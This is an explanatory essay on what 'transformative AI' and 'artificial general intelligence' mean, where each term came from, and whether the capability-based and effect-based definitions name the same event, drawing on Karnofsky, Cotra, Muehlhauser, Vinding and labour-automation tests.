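# Transformative AI and Artificial General Intelligence: What Each Term Means and Whether They Name the Same Event

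## What the two terms name and where they came from

Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by what a system can do. AI is transformative if it brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. AGI is AI with roughly the breadth and level of ability that humans have, although people who use the term disagree about which abilities count, how many a system needs and how well it must perform.

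People often use the terms interchangeably, partly because both have been used for AI that can do all or nearly all economically valuable work at a competitive cost. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) collects definitions published by AI companies, including OpenAI's, which describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), the essay that introduced "transformative AI", counts AI able to do the tasks of most of the world's jobs as one form of it. A reader of these passages could reasonably conclude that the two terms mean the same thing. Definitions can't settle whether they do, because that depends on facts about economies and machines.

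### How "artificial general intelligence" arose

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper on arms races by Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland. *Nanotechnology and International Security* is mostly about how the balance of power would change if rival states acquired machines that could copy themselves and then build weapons in bulk. Late in the paper, Gubrud presents advanced AI as another route to the same danger, because it could run a war economy without people. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are usable wherever industry or the military would otherwise need a human intelligence. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine or planning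 a battle. His definition therefore describes both a mind and the work it could take over, and later disputes about the term have tended to concern how the two are related.

Hardly anyone noticed the paper, and about five years later a group of AI researchers came up with the same term independently. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and could not find a title. "Real AI" seemed too controversial. Goertzel emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel was lukewarm but liked the other suggestions less. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), on a Chinese technology site, adds that Gubrud said in an online discussion around 2005 that he had used the phrase first,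 and that Legg remembers the group's response as, more or less, "who are you?"

The group wanted a new term because the AI that worked was narrow. Each program could do one kind of task, such as playing chess or helping with a medical diagnosis. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for the broader ambition, but Goertzel and Pennachin saw two problems with that term. It implied that narrow programs were "weak AI", which seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built Deep Blue, a very strong chess computer. Philosophers also used "strong AI" for the thesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General" avoided both problems and echoed the "g factor", psychologists' name for what IQ tests are supposed to measure.

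Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, illustrates the contrast with the pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else. Goertzel admits that "general" is still an awkward word, since every real system will be better at some problems than at others. If no system is fully general, somebody has to decide how much generality is enough, because the term doesn't specify how much.

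The term spread slowly at first. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* says he popularised the phrase in 2007. An annual research conference of the same name began in 2008. Musser describes the term's early users as dissidents in a field that had grown embarrassed about thinking machines. They expected machines to surpass human ability, and Goertzel still calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

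### How "transformative AI" arose

The term "transformative AI" came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. In 2016 it was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority, and Karnofsky wrote his essay to give some background to that choice. A funder comparing causes wants to know how many people each one affects, and how deeply, so Karnofsky began with the most significant developments in history and asked whether AI could compare with them. He defined the new term by reference to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which in his view had both permanently altered the nature of civilisation. Open Philanthropy has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving, and announced that its mission would stay the same (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

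Karnofsky also wanted the term "transformative AI" to cover AI with large gaps in its abilities. A system that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments to test them, but do little else that people do, might still speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did. By his definition, that system would be transformative without being AGI. The broader term was useful for a grant-maker because even a limited system could bring benefits and dangers well worth preparing for. It is also harder to dismiss transformation as remote if there are many routes to it, some of which do not require AI to match every human ability. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the term was gaining ground in AI policy because "AGI" and similar terms imply that only human-level or sufficiently general systems warrant concern.

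Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, complains that most people who met the definition underestimated how large a change it meant, perhaps because they had heard so much talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something far smaller. To correct this, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the original industrial revolution is much larger than the changes caused by the Black Death or the two world wars. It is also larger than the changes from what people call the second and third industrial revolutions, which brought mass electricity and the computer, so a technology can reach every home and office and still fall far short of being transformative.

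### Distinctions that everyday speech blurs

The histories of the two terms already show a contrast between capability and effect. Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI*, a reference entry on a site for AI safety researchers, uses AGI to refer to specific capabilities an AI may have, and transformative AI to refer to its effects on human well-being, whether these come through the economy, state power or international security. Cars show the same difference. A mechanic can measure an engine's power on a test bench, but not the growth of suburbs or the decline of the horse trade, which also depended on roads, fuel prices and where people chose to live. Similarly, an AI could meet a capability-based definition in a laboratory, but it could meet an effect-based one only through its effects on the world, which may be clear only in hindsight.

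Doing a task is also different from doing a job. Marking a spelling test is one task in a teacher's job, which also includes planning lessons, calming a class and talking to worried parents. A machine that marks every test perfectly saves the teacher a few hours a week. Even a system that is competent at many separate tasks may not get the job done. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI system ran on its own. The system fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too freely and lost $62,000 in four months. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research group, tried six recent models on real tasks from its own work and found that none met the standard it expects of an employee. The test covers one employer and one kind of work, but it is closer to a job than most examinations are.

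Being able to do work also differs from being deployed to do it. A robot mower can cut a lawn unattended, but on a street where nobody has bought one, people still mow their own lawns. Cost, habit, law and trust all affect whether a capable machine is used. Karnofsky made this distinction when he wrote that AI systems able to do scientists' work unaided would not necessarily do it that way, since people and machines together might make faster progress.

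AI can automate work, as a washing machine does the laundry, or assist the person doing it, as a satnav helps a driver find the way. The same system can do either, depending on how people set it up, and an observer who sees only that more work is getting done may not be able to tell which is happening. Goertzel told Musser in a September 2026 interview that he could have done everything GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI had just released, did for him, only more slowly. For him, at least, that is assistance, though it could still add up to a great deal if millions of people got the same help.

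Finally, definitions differ on whether physical work counts as well as cognitive work. When a kitchen pipe leaks, working out the likely cause from a description is cognitive work, and repairing the pipe is physical work. Current AI is much further along with the diagnosis than with the repair. The examples of office work in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, are all done on a computer: filling in forms, updating customer records, and testing software. Fletcher and Khan quote Google's version of AGI, which requires AI to match humans at "most cognitive tasks" and so does not require it to do the repair. OpenAI's phrase about economically valuable work covers physical work too, including plumbing. A system could therefore satisfy Google's wording years before it satisfied OpenAI's.

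### Growth, doubling time and productivity

Because "comparable to the industrial revolution" is vague, people who want to measure progress towards transformative AI often use economic statistics. Economic growth is the yearly percentage increase in the goods and services an economy produces, adjusted for inflation. Growth compounds like interest on savings, so small differences in the growth rate lead to large differences in output over a lifetime.

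Doubling time expresses a growth rate in years. For modest rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives a good estimate. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, and one growing at 7% doubles in about ten. At 30%, by the exact formula (ln 2 / ln 1.3), it doubles in a little over two and a half years, so it would double twice before a newborn started school. Whether AI could produce such growth is disputed, but these doubling times show why a sustained change in the growth rate would be hard to miss.

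An economy can grow because it uses more workers and machines, or because it gets more out of the ones it has. Total factor productivity (TFP) tracks the second of these: it is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a bakery doubles its ovens and its bakers and sells twice as many loaves, its TFP has not moved. If the same bakers with the same ovens find a better schedule and sell a tenth more, TFP has risen by 10%. Economists commonly write this as

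Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (buildings, machines, software), L is labour, α is the share of income that goes to capital, and A is TFP. Nobody observes A directly. Economists calculate it as what remains once they have accounted for the growth of the inputs. Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, with a capital share of one third. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and labour for about 0.67, which leaves about 1.33 points for TFP.

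Under this way of counting, if a company installs more servers to run more copies of an AI system, the servers count as capital, and the extra output need not raise total factor productivity (TFP). If better software lets the same servers do more, much of the gain will probably appear as TFP. AI could therefore make an economy grow very fast while TFP, the usual measure of technical progress, rose only modestly.

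### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI agents, systems that carry out long pieces of work on a computer with little supervision, now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, though not dependably. Huxiu puts the length of task that Astra can handle alone at about twelve hours with a 50% success rate, but seventy minutes with an 80% rate. The results in mathematics are more startling. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was probably the best-known open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof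 takes up 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and that independent mathematicians had verified it with several checking programs by the next day. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Yet most economic life looks familiar. People still commute to jobs with the titles they had five years ago, and Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI intensively were more likely than others to be hiring. Huxiu also reports, however, that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was 19% below the expected level.

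Some prominent people think this is already enough for AGI. OpenAI said at Astra's launch that the model likely marks the onset of AGI, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words that gave Franzen's *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026) its title. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, agreed that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Musser observes that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

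The economy still looks familiar, which suggests that transformative AI has not arrived. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because Muehlhauser allows that the transformation could be more or less locked in before anyone has lived through it.

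## The first view: transformative AI is known by the change it causes

Karnofsky gave two definitions of transformative AI in his 2016 essay. The short one is AI that "precipitates a transition" at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought this conveyed the idea but left a lot to judgment, so he added a detailed definition, under which AI is transformative if it meets any one of three conditions.

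### Two definitions that can disagree

One condition is that AI can do, without human help, everything human scientists would have to do to develop a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition. Suppose an AI system designed a cheap fusion reactor from start to finish. The system would meet the condition if historians later agreed that cheap fusion had remade civilisation, but the same system would not meet it if fusion turned out to matter about as much as the jet engine.

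Another condition is that AI can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. AI could pass one of these thresholds without passing the other. In a world of ten workers where six earn $5,000 a year and four earn $50,000, AI that could replace only the four well-paid workers would cover 40% of the jobs but 87% of the wages. Actual wages are unequal too, so AI that could do only well-paid office work might pass the wage threshold long before the jobs threshold. Specifying 2016 keeps the thresholds from moving as machines take over old kinds of work and people move into new ones.

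The last condition covers technology that consists largely of AI, such as surveillance systems or autonomous weapons, if it becomes the main driver of the transition. In this case AI changes the world directly, rather than through something else it invents, as in the science condition.

Karnofsky pointed out that neither definition strictly implies the other. AI that could do most of the jobs of 2016 at a competitive price would meet the detailed definition as soon as its developers finished it. If every government then banned it, no transition would follow, and it would not meet the short definition. Conversely, AI might be able to do nine tenths of scientific research but depend on people for the rest. It would meet none of the detailed definition's three conditions, yet people and machines together might still bring about a change as large as the industrial revolution. Karnofsky nonetheless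 thought that anything that met the detailed definition would quite probably meet the short one.

The jobs condition describes an ability, so AI could meet it without ever being used. The founding statement of the effect-based view therefore contains a capability-based test, close to the full-automation definition. Karnofsky included this test because he wanted people to be able to picture how they would judge whether transformative AI existed at a given date, and a machine that can do most jobs is much easier to picture than a civilisation nobody has seen. He based his own forecasts on the detailed definition.

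He also compared his term with three others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "superintelligence" is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. AGI, in Wikipedia's wording at the time, was a machine that could do any intellectual task a human can. "High-level machine intelligence" meant AI that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In Karnofsky's view, anything that fitted one of these descriptions would probably meet the jobs condition and therefore probably bring about a transition. But AI could also be transformative without fitting any of them, by outperforming people in a few domains.

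For this reason he called transformative AI "for the most part" a less restrictive term than AGI. It is broader only in the sense that there are more ways to qualify, and an AGI doesn't automatically qualify. An AGI that cost a million dollars an hour to run would be too expensive to meet the jobs condition, and one that its makers kept locked in a laboratory might never cause a transition.

### How large the change has to be

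A reader could accept both definitions and still have little idea how much change they require. Muehlhauser tried to correct this in 2019 with his six charts, which drew on his longer study, *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* In that study, he measured health by life expectancy at birth, and economic well-being by output per head and the share of people in extreme poverty. He measured people's power to live the life they want by the daily energy available per person, war-making capacity, and the share of people who live in democracies.

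Muehlhauser used war-making capacity, an odd item on a list of measures of well-being, as a stand-in for technology in general. A society that can fly bombs to the other side of the world in hours can also fly people and goods there, and one that can mass-produce chemical weapons can probably mass-produce fertiliser. War-making capacity is also easier to track because people have always kept unusually good records of their wars.

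Life expectancy and economic output per head both rose far above their pre-industrial levels. Global life expectancy probably stayed between 25 and 30 years until the industrial revolution, and by 2000 it was about 36 years above its highest earlier level. World output per head, in 1990 dollars adjusted for the cost of living, stayed between roughly 90 and 200 from ancient times until 1800. It reached 300 in 1850, 679 in 1900 and 6,539 in 2000, more than thirty times the top of the earlier range. For comparison, Muehlhauser guessed that a universal cure for cancer, though a huge benefit, would have a vastly smaller impact than AI that could automate most human labour.

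Muehlhauser found no usable long-run data on happiness or social ties, so the charts would not show even a large change in either. He also assumed for convenience that the industrial revolution caused the changes that followed it, and admitted that this was "quite plausibly wrong".

The figures also show how slowly a transformation can appear in the statistics. By 1850, decades after factories had begun to adopt steam engines, world output per head was only 50% above the upper end of its ancient range. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam came only after 1830 because the sectors that first used it made up a small part of the economy. Someone applying Muehlhauser's measures in 1820 would have had little reason to think anything unusual was happening.

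### Putting a number on it

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wanted a more exact definition for her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*. She noted that the world economy grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. By analogy, she defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster than it does now. In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research, she said this would mean the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of about every 25, as it does now.

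An economy that doubles every T years has an annual growth rate of

g = 2^(1/T) − 1

With T = 25 this gives 2^0.04 − 1, or about 2.8% a year. With T = 2.5 it gives 2^0.4 − 1, or about 32% a year, which is as much as the economy now grows in a decade. The second rate is slightly more than ten times the first because growth compounds. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* rounds the threshold to about 20–30% a year, and even at 20% the economy would double in just under four years.

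Cotra's definition requires only that the software could cause this acceleration if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Software would therefore count as transformative even if most firms had yet to install it, which avoids the problem of the delay that Crafts found with steam. But because her threshold depends on what AI would do if it were used that widely, an economist can't check it by looking up last year's growth rate.

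Cotra's reference point for such software was a virtual worker, a program that can do whatever a person working remotely can do, about as well, as quickly and as cheaply. She told Filan that training one today would be "sufficient if not quite necessary" for a transformation. It would be sufficient, she thought, because people could run many copies throughout the economy. But she also thought a program with serious gaps might make up for them by being superhuman at other things, or several specialised programs might together have the same effect. She didn't think a program far less capable than a human in many respects would be transformative.

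The sufficiency claim is the easier of the two to challenge, because it depends on the assumption that an unlimited supply of remote workers would speed up an economy in which people still have to lay bricks and nurse patients by hand.

Cotra's figures suggest that, for the purposes of her forecast, transformative AI and human-level AI were close together. She allowed that a transformative program might need only about a tenth of the brain's computing power if human engineers designed as well as evolution does, since it would not have to do everything a brain does. She then raised the estimate about a hundredfold because engineers usually design less efficiently than evolution. The initial tenfold reduction was small compared with the range of her estimates of the computation needed for training, which spanned about 22 factors of ten.

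Epoch AI's summary of the report suggests in a footnote that Cotra would probably have used the same comparisons with the brain even if she had defined transformative AI somewhat differently. If that is right, the date in her forecast came from a guess about capability, although the forecast mattered because of the effect on growth.

### Lesser transformations

People were already using "transformative" for changes that would fall short of 30% growth. By 2018 the consultancy Deloitte was describing how AI was transforming finance, and the White House thought it was transforming American life. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone, in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four more careful definitions and found all of them ambiguous. One of these, Horowitz's 2018 definition, covers AI that can go beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. It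 mentions abilities but not effects, so the contrast between transformative AI and artificial general intelligence was starting to blur.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed that a transformative change of any size is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it, however determined, knowledgeable and well funded. Getting rid of electricity now, for example, would probably kill enormous numbers of people. Transformations then differ in how many parts of life they affect and in how extreme the changes are. On this basis the authors distinguished three levels:

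- *Narrowly transformative AI* could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- *Transformative AI* could change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A widespread rise in productivity would be one sign of it.
- *Radically transformative AI* could also change the measures of human progress themselves, on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

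The names can mislead, because only what they call radically transformative AI is as large a change as what Karnofsky meant by transformative AI. Someone who forecasts "transformative AI" in the sense of the electricity comparison is predicting a much smaller change than Karnofsky did. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype*, written for policymakers, finds the same range of meanings in the literature, from effects that AI already has on some industries to a new industrial revolution.

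This grading is useful mainly because it separates those claims. Irreversibility matters less than its place in the scheme suggests, and the breadth and size of a change seem to matter much more. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's examples include the QWERTY keyboard, which typists have been stuck with since the 1870s but which nobody would call a turning point in civilisation.

The levels don't have to arrive in order, either. Nuclear weapons changed warfare without leading, at least directly, to broader change. The authors also think a sudden technical advance could bring a radical transformation with no smaller one beforehand as a warning. A government that waited for AI to have an impact like electricity's before preparing for anything larger might therefore wait too long.

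### Why define AI by its effect

The best reason for defining AI by its effect is that people want to prepare for the effect. A finance ministry that depends on income tax needs to know whether wages will collapse, and it makes little difference to the budget whether one general mind or forty specialised programs cause the collapse. Cotra gave Filan a similar reason for Open Philanthropy's choice of term. The organisation wanted to refer to whatever might be intensely good or bad about AI without first settling whether the AI would be a single program, or whether it could have feelings or love anyone.

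A capability-based definition requires somebody to decide in advance which abilities matter. Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless*, explains that this once seemed harmless because AI that improved smoothly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, might have met all the competing definitions at about the same time. AI's abilities have in fact been much less even, so two people can agree about every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. An effect-based definition avoids that dispute because any combination of abilities counts if the consequences are large enough.

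Economic history may also offer a natural place to draw the line. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* (2025) estimates that world output grew by under 0.01% a year in the stone age, by less than 1% after people took up farming, and by single-digit percentages since industrialisation. If the pattern continued, another age would bring sustained double-digit growth. The two earlier jumps suggest that a tenfold acceleration is a less arbitrary threshold than it might look, though two cases are weak evidence of a pattern.

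Defining transformative AI by its effects leaves the machine itself vague. Filan suggested to Cotra that her definition left open what the program would look like or even what it would do, and she agreed that this was a drawback. She said that people within Open Philanthropy thought in terms of more concrete models. Such a definition is also hard to apply in advance, because nobody can observe an effect before it happens. Each of the main definitions deals with this by referring to effects AI could have. Karnofsky's detailed version refers to what AI is "capable of", Cotra's to what it would do if people used it wherever that was profitable, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's to its "potential". This makes the definitions usable ahead of time, but applying them then requires judging capability, since the main evidence about what an AI system could cause is what it can do.

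### Whether it has already happened

Magnus Vinding argued in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (2021) that a huge acceleration was not the most likely future. He later questioned the definition itself in a public exchange with Karnofsky, in response to *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, part of Karnofsky's series of essays on when such AI might arrive. In that essay, Karnofsky described transformative AI even more loosely, as AI powerful enough to bring about a "new, qualitatively different future", and focused on systems that could automate scientific progress.

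Vinding objected that, on a natural reading of the industrial revolution standard, existing software has plausibly met it already. The world economy almost tripled between 1760 and 1840, a common dating of the industrial revolution, and grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. The annual growth rates were a little under 1.4% and about 4.3%, respectively. The later period also saw one superpower fall and another rise, and it could not have gone as it did without software.

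The arithmetic is right, but it compares how much the economy grew in total and leaves out how much its growth sped up. The industrial revolution stands out because growth rose to a new level and stayed there. Open Philanthropy's review of the evidence finds that growth has not increased since about 1900, so computers arrived in an economy that was already growing quickly and did not move it to a faster rate of growth. Vinding's own essay supports this answer, since one of his reasons for doubting an explosion is that innovation has slowed down. His dates also leave out most of what people credit to the industrial revolution, since on Muehlhauser's figures nearly all of the rise in output per head came after 1840.

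Even so, the objection weakens the short definition. "Comparable to the industrial revolution" doesn't specify whether to compare total growth, the change in growth or the upheaval in politics and daily life, and Vinding is right if the measure is total growth. Cotra's version avoids the objection only because she chose the change in growth. She also chose to measure that change as a multiple rather than in percentage points. Going from 0.1% to 1% added 0.9 percentage points to annual growth, while going from 2.8% to 28% would add about 25. Both are tenfold accelerations, but someone who used percentage points would set a far lower threshold for AI.

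Vinding also questioned how growth could be attributed to AI. Growth might speed up tenfold while software kept roughly its current share of the economy. Software would be essential to that growth, but so would many other things, and it isn't clear whether software would then count as transformative. Vinding called this a relatively minor point. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone concede something similar about earlier revolutions, which seem to have come from clusters of technologies interacting with society. They answer that AI may itself be such a cluster, because the same methods lead to machine vision, language systems and robots. This answer helps much more if most of the important inventions turn out to be forms of AI than if AI shares the credit with, say, cheap energy.

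His most serious objection was that a slow transition could matter just as much. Suppose growth fell to 1% a year and stayed there for 150 years. The world economy would end up only about four and a half times its present size, and Cotra's growth-based definition would never apply. Yet in that time AI could gradually change what people value, or permanently fix some set of values, and these are among the outcomes that people who worry about transformative AI fear most.

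This objection seems decisive against defining transformative AI by growth. It has much less force against Karnofsky's 2016 wording, which sets no speed and covers surveillance and weapons as well as economic change. Muehlhauser's measures would also pick up part of Vinding's slow scenario, since the share of people living in democracies could fall to zero while output grew slowly. It makes sense to treat fast growth as one sign of a transformation, and a fairly convincing one, but a transformation could be under way without it.

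Karnofsky agreed that the term "transformative AI" was vague and that he couldn't simply hand it to superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting clearly specified events. He still thought it referred to something important, and he had not seen a better way to describe it. He liked Cotra's fuller definition and thought it could give most people a pretty good idea of what he meant. A footnote to that definition allows that AI could be transformative without affecting growth in the way she described.

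Vinding disagreed. He thought the term was not much clearer than "advanced AI" or "powerful AI". He also asked why Karnofsky was giving transformative AI a more than 10% chance of arriving within 15 years if the concept didn't suit forecasts that anyone could settle.

The evidence favours Vinding on whether people understand the term. Muehlhauser, of Karnofsky's own organisation, wrote his clarification in 2019 because most people who encountered the definition had misunderstood it. Karnofsky's case is stronger on the term's purpose. Cotra told Filan that the forecast mattered most for deciding whether transformative AI within 10 to 20 years was likely enough to justify putting more money into AI risk and less into other causes. A grant-maker can decide that without an exact threshold, because AI that met any of these definitions would be important enough to prepare for. Two forecasters betting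 on a year would first need to agree on one of the definitions.

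## The second view: the milestone is the automation of economically valuable work

To predict a date, forecasters need a condition they can check, and the share of paid work that AI can do looks easier to check than a comparison with the industrial revolution. One of Karnofsky's three conditions is of this kind, with a threshold of most jobs or more than half of wages. Other writers use such a condition as the whole definition, and some call the milestone AGI while others call it transformative AI.

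### Where the test came from

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. To pass, AI programs would have to perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform, and the fraction they could do acceptably would measure progress towards human-level AI. Nilsson gave a sample of job titles from an American employment listing. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces 22 of them, including computer programmer, paralegal, geographer, dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide. About half of the 22 involve physical work. Nilsson expected some colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult. He replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?", since humans do all of those jobs.

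Humans collectively do every economically valuable job, but no single human can do them all. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, suggests making the test more exact by listing the economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. MIRI admits that this is a bit unfair, because probably nobody could pass a long list of such exams. But many unusually skilled people might pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each one. MIRI expects an AGI to get through the training much faster, because it would have near-perfect memory and no need for sleep.

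By then the researchers who had taken up the term AGI were using Nilsson's idea too. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Adams, Arel and ten colleagues, including Goertzel, thought human intelligence was too varied for a fine-grained measure. They settled for what they called a pragmatic goal, based on Nilsson's view that real human-level AI would make it possible to automate most of the tasks people do for pay.

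OpenAI put a similar test at the centre of its mission in 2018, when its Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This covers most work rather than every job on a list, but requires AI to outperform humans, which is a higher bar than Nilsson's "acceptably". "Highly autonomous" also excludes systems that need close human supervision. Fletcher and Khan point out that company definitions like this one don't specify which humans AI has to outperform, and the best translators are much better than average ones.

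OpenAI's chief executive has since restated the company's mission without the Charter's definition of AGI. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) still wants AGI to benefit all of humanity, and wants to put "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible, but he does not mention economically valuable work. It is therefore unclear whether the Charter's definition still applies when OpenAI makes claims about AGI.

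### One test, two names

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) applied this test to transformative AI, which they defined as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing humans in at least 50% of economically useful work. At three AI conferences in 2018, 164 people completed their survey about AI able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that humans were doing for pay. At the two higher levels, they asked separately about a collection of narrow systems that could together do the tasks and about one broadly capable system. The questionnaire used neither "transformative AI" nor any of the usual terms for AGI, so respondents' estimates of how much work AI could do would fit either term equally well.

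Open Philanthropy introduced "transformative AI" in 2016, but seven years later it used "AGI" for a stricter version of the labour test. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) offered $225,000 in prizes for essays on two questions, one of which was how likely AGI was to exist by 2043. They defined AGI as AI that people could train quickly and affordably to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks" at or below roughly the cost of human labour. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that AGI was notoriously thorny to define and said the judges' real concern was the threat from advanced AI, so it also welcomed essays about transformative AI.

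Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) combined the two names in their contest entry, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They used "transformative AGI" for whatever met the contest's definition, because "AGI" alone could refer to a system that did fewer tasks, or did them slowly or at great expense. They listed some achievements that would not individually meet the definition, including self-driving vehicles that automated every driving job and robots that could run a warehouse with almost no people.

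METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses "AGI" to mean AI that takes over "the vast majority of non-physical work" and does it as well as an expert, even on complicated, months-long projects. Cotra's virtual worker, a program that can do whatever a remote employee can, would nearly meet this definition. AISafety.info, an introductory site about AI risk, gives the same virtual worker as an example of transformative AI.

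Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has a test that has been used for both terms. According to Fletcher and Khan, he prefers "transformative AI" to "AGI" and would recognise it by an "Economic Turing Test". An AI agent passes the test for a particular job if it does the work and the employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Transformative AI has arrived once AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. But Lenny's Newsletter, which published an interview with Mann, presents the test as a way to tell when we have achieved AGI, and in the transcript, *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, the host introduces it the same way.

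Economists use the terms just as loosely. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) is about systems that can automate essentially all work. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) is about AI that can perform all cognitive tasks at human level and thus automate them. Anton Korinek co-wrote both papers, and they describe almost the same possibility, except that the second is limited to cognitive tasks.

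*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives the most demanding definition among economists. It defines transformative AI as algorithms that let unaided machines "perform every economically valuable task better than humans". This is much stricter than Karnofsky's comparison with the industrial revolution, which the paper quotes as if it were equivalent. His comparison did not require AI to replace workers at all, and even his wage condition required AI to perform tasks accounting for only a little over half of wages. The paper also says that transformative AI "largely coincides" with AGI but has a somewhat higher bar, because it has to be useful across the whole economy. Karnofsky mostly considered transformative AI the less demanding of the two. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) kept the 2025 definition and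 accepted that there was already evidence for classing current models as AGI, though the transformation itself had not occurred.

Defining both terms as full automation makes them name the same event by stipulation. It provides no evidence that AI as broad as a human mind would arrive together with a change as large as the industrial revolution, which is why Growiec and Prettner's use of Karnofsky is risky. Machines able to do every job better than people would quite plausibly bring about a change on that scale, but it doesn't follow that only such machines would.

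METR lists two definitions of "AGI" that don't mention work: $100 billion in profits and 10% annual growth in world output. Fletcher and Khan trace the profit figure to leaked documents about the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, in which a declaration of AGI would have contractual consequences. Both definitions describe effects, although "AGI" usually refers to a capability. The profit test has little to do with automation, since a company could earn $100 billion by selling assistants to people who all kept their jobs.

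### What the definitions leave open

The definitions differ most visibly in the share of work AI must automate: half for Mann, "most" for the Charter, "nearly all" for the contest and "every" task for Growiec and Prettner. In *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) object that the 50% threshold in Gruetzemacher's own survey is only a lower bound. AI that did half of all work and AI that did all of it would both count as transformative, though they would lead to very different societies.

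A share also needs a unit. Nilsson counted jobs, Mann counts jobs weighted by pay, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted each distinct task once, regardless of how many people did it. Taken literally, their definition gives driving a lorry the same weight as tuning a harpsichord. The Charter gives no unit for "economically valuable work", although the phrase seems to suggest money more than headcount.

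Nilsson's list includes physical work, but METR's definition does not. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought the contest's "nearly all" tasks had to include it, so their forecast has a separate step for inventing cheap, capable robots. In a footnote, Growiec and colleagues acknowledge that physical work may take longer to automate than mental work. If it does, AI could meet METR's definition well before it meets the contest's.

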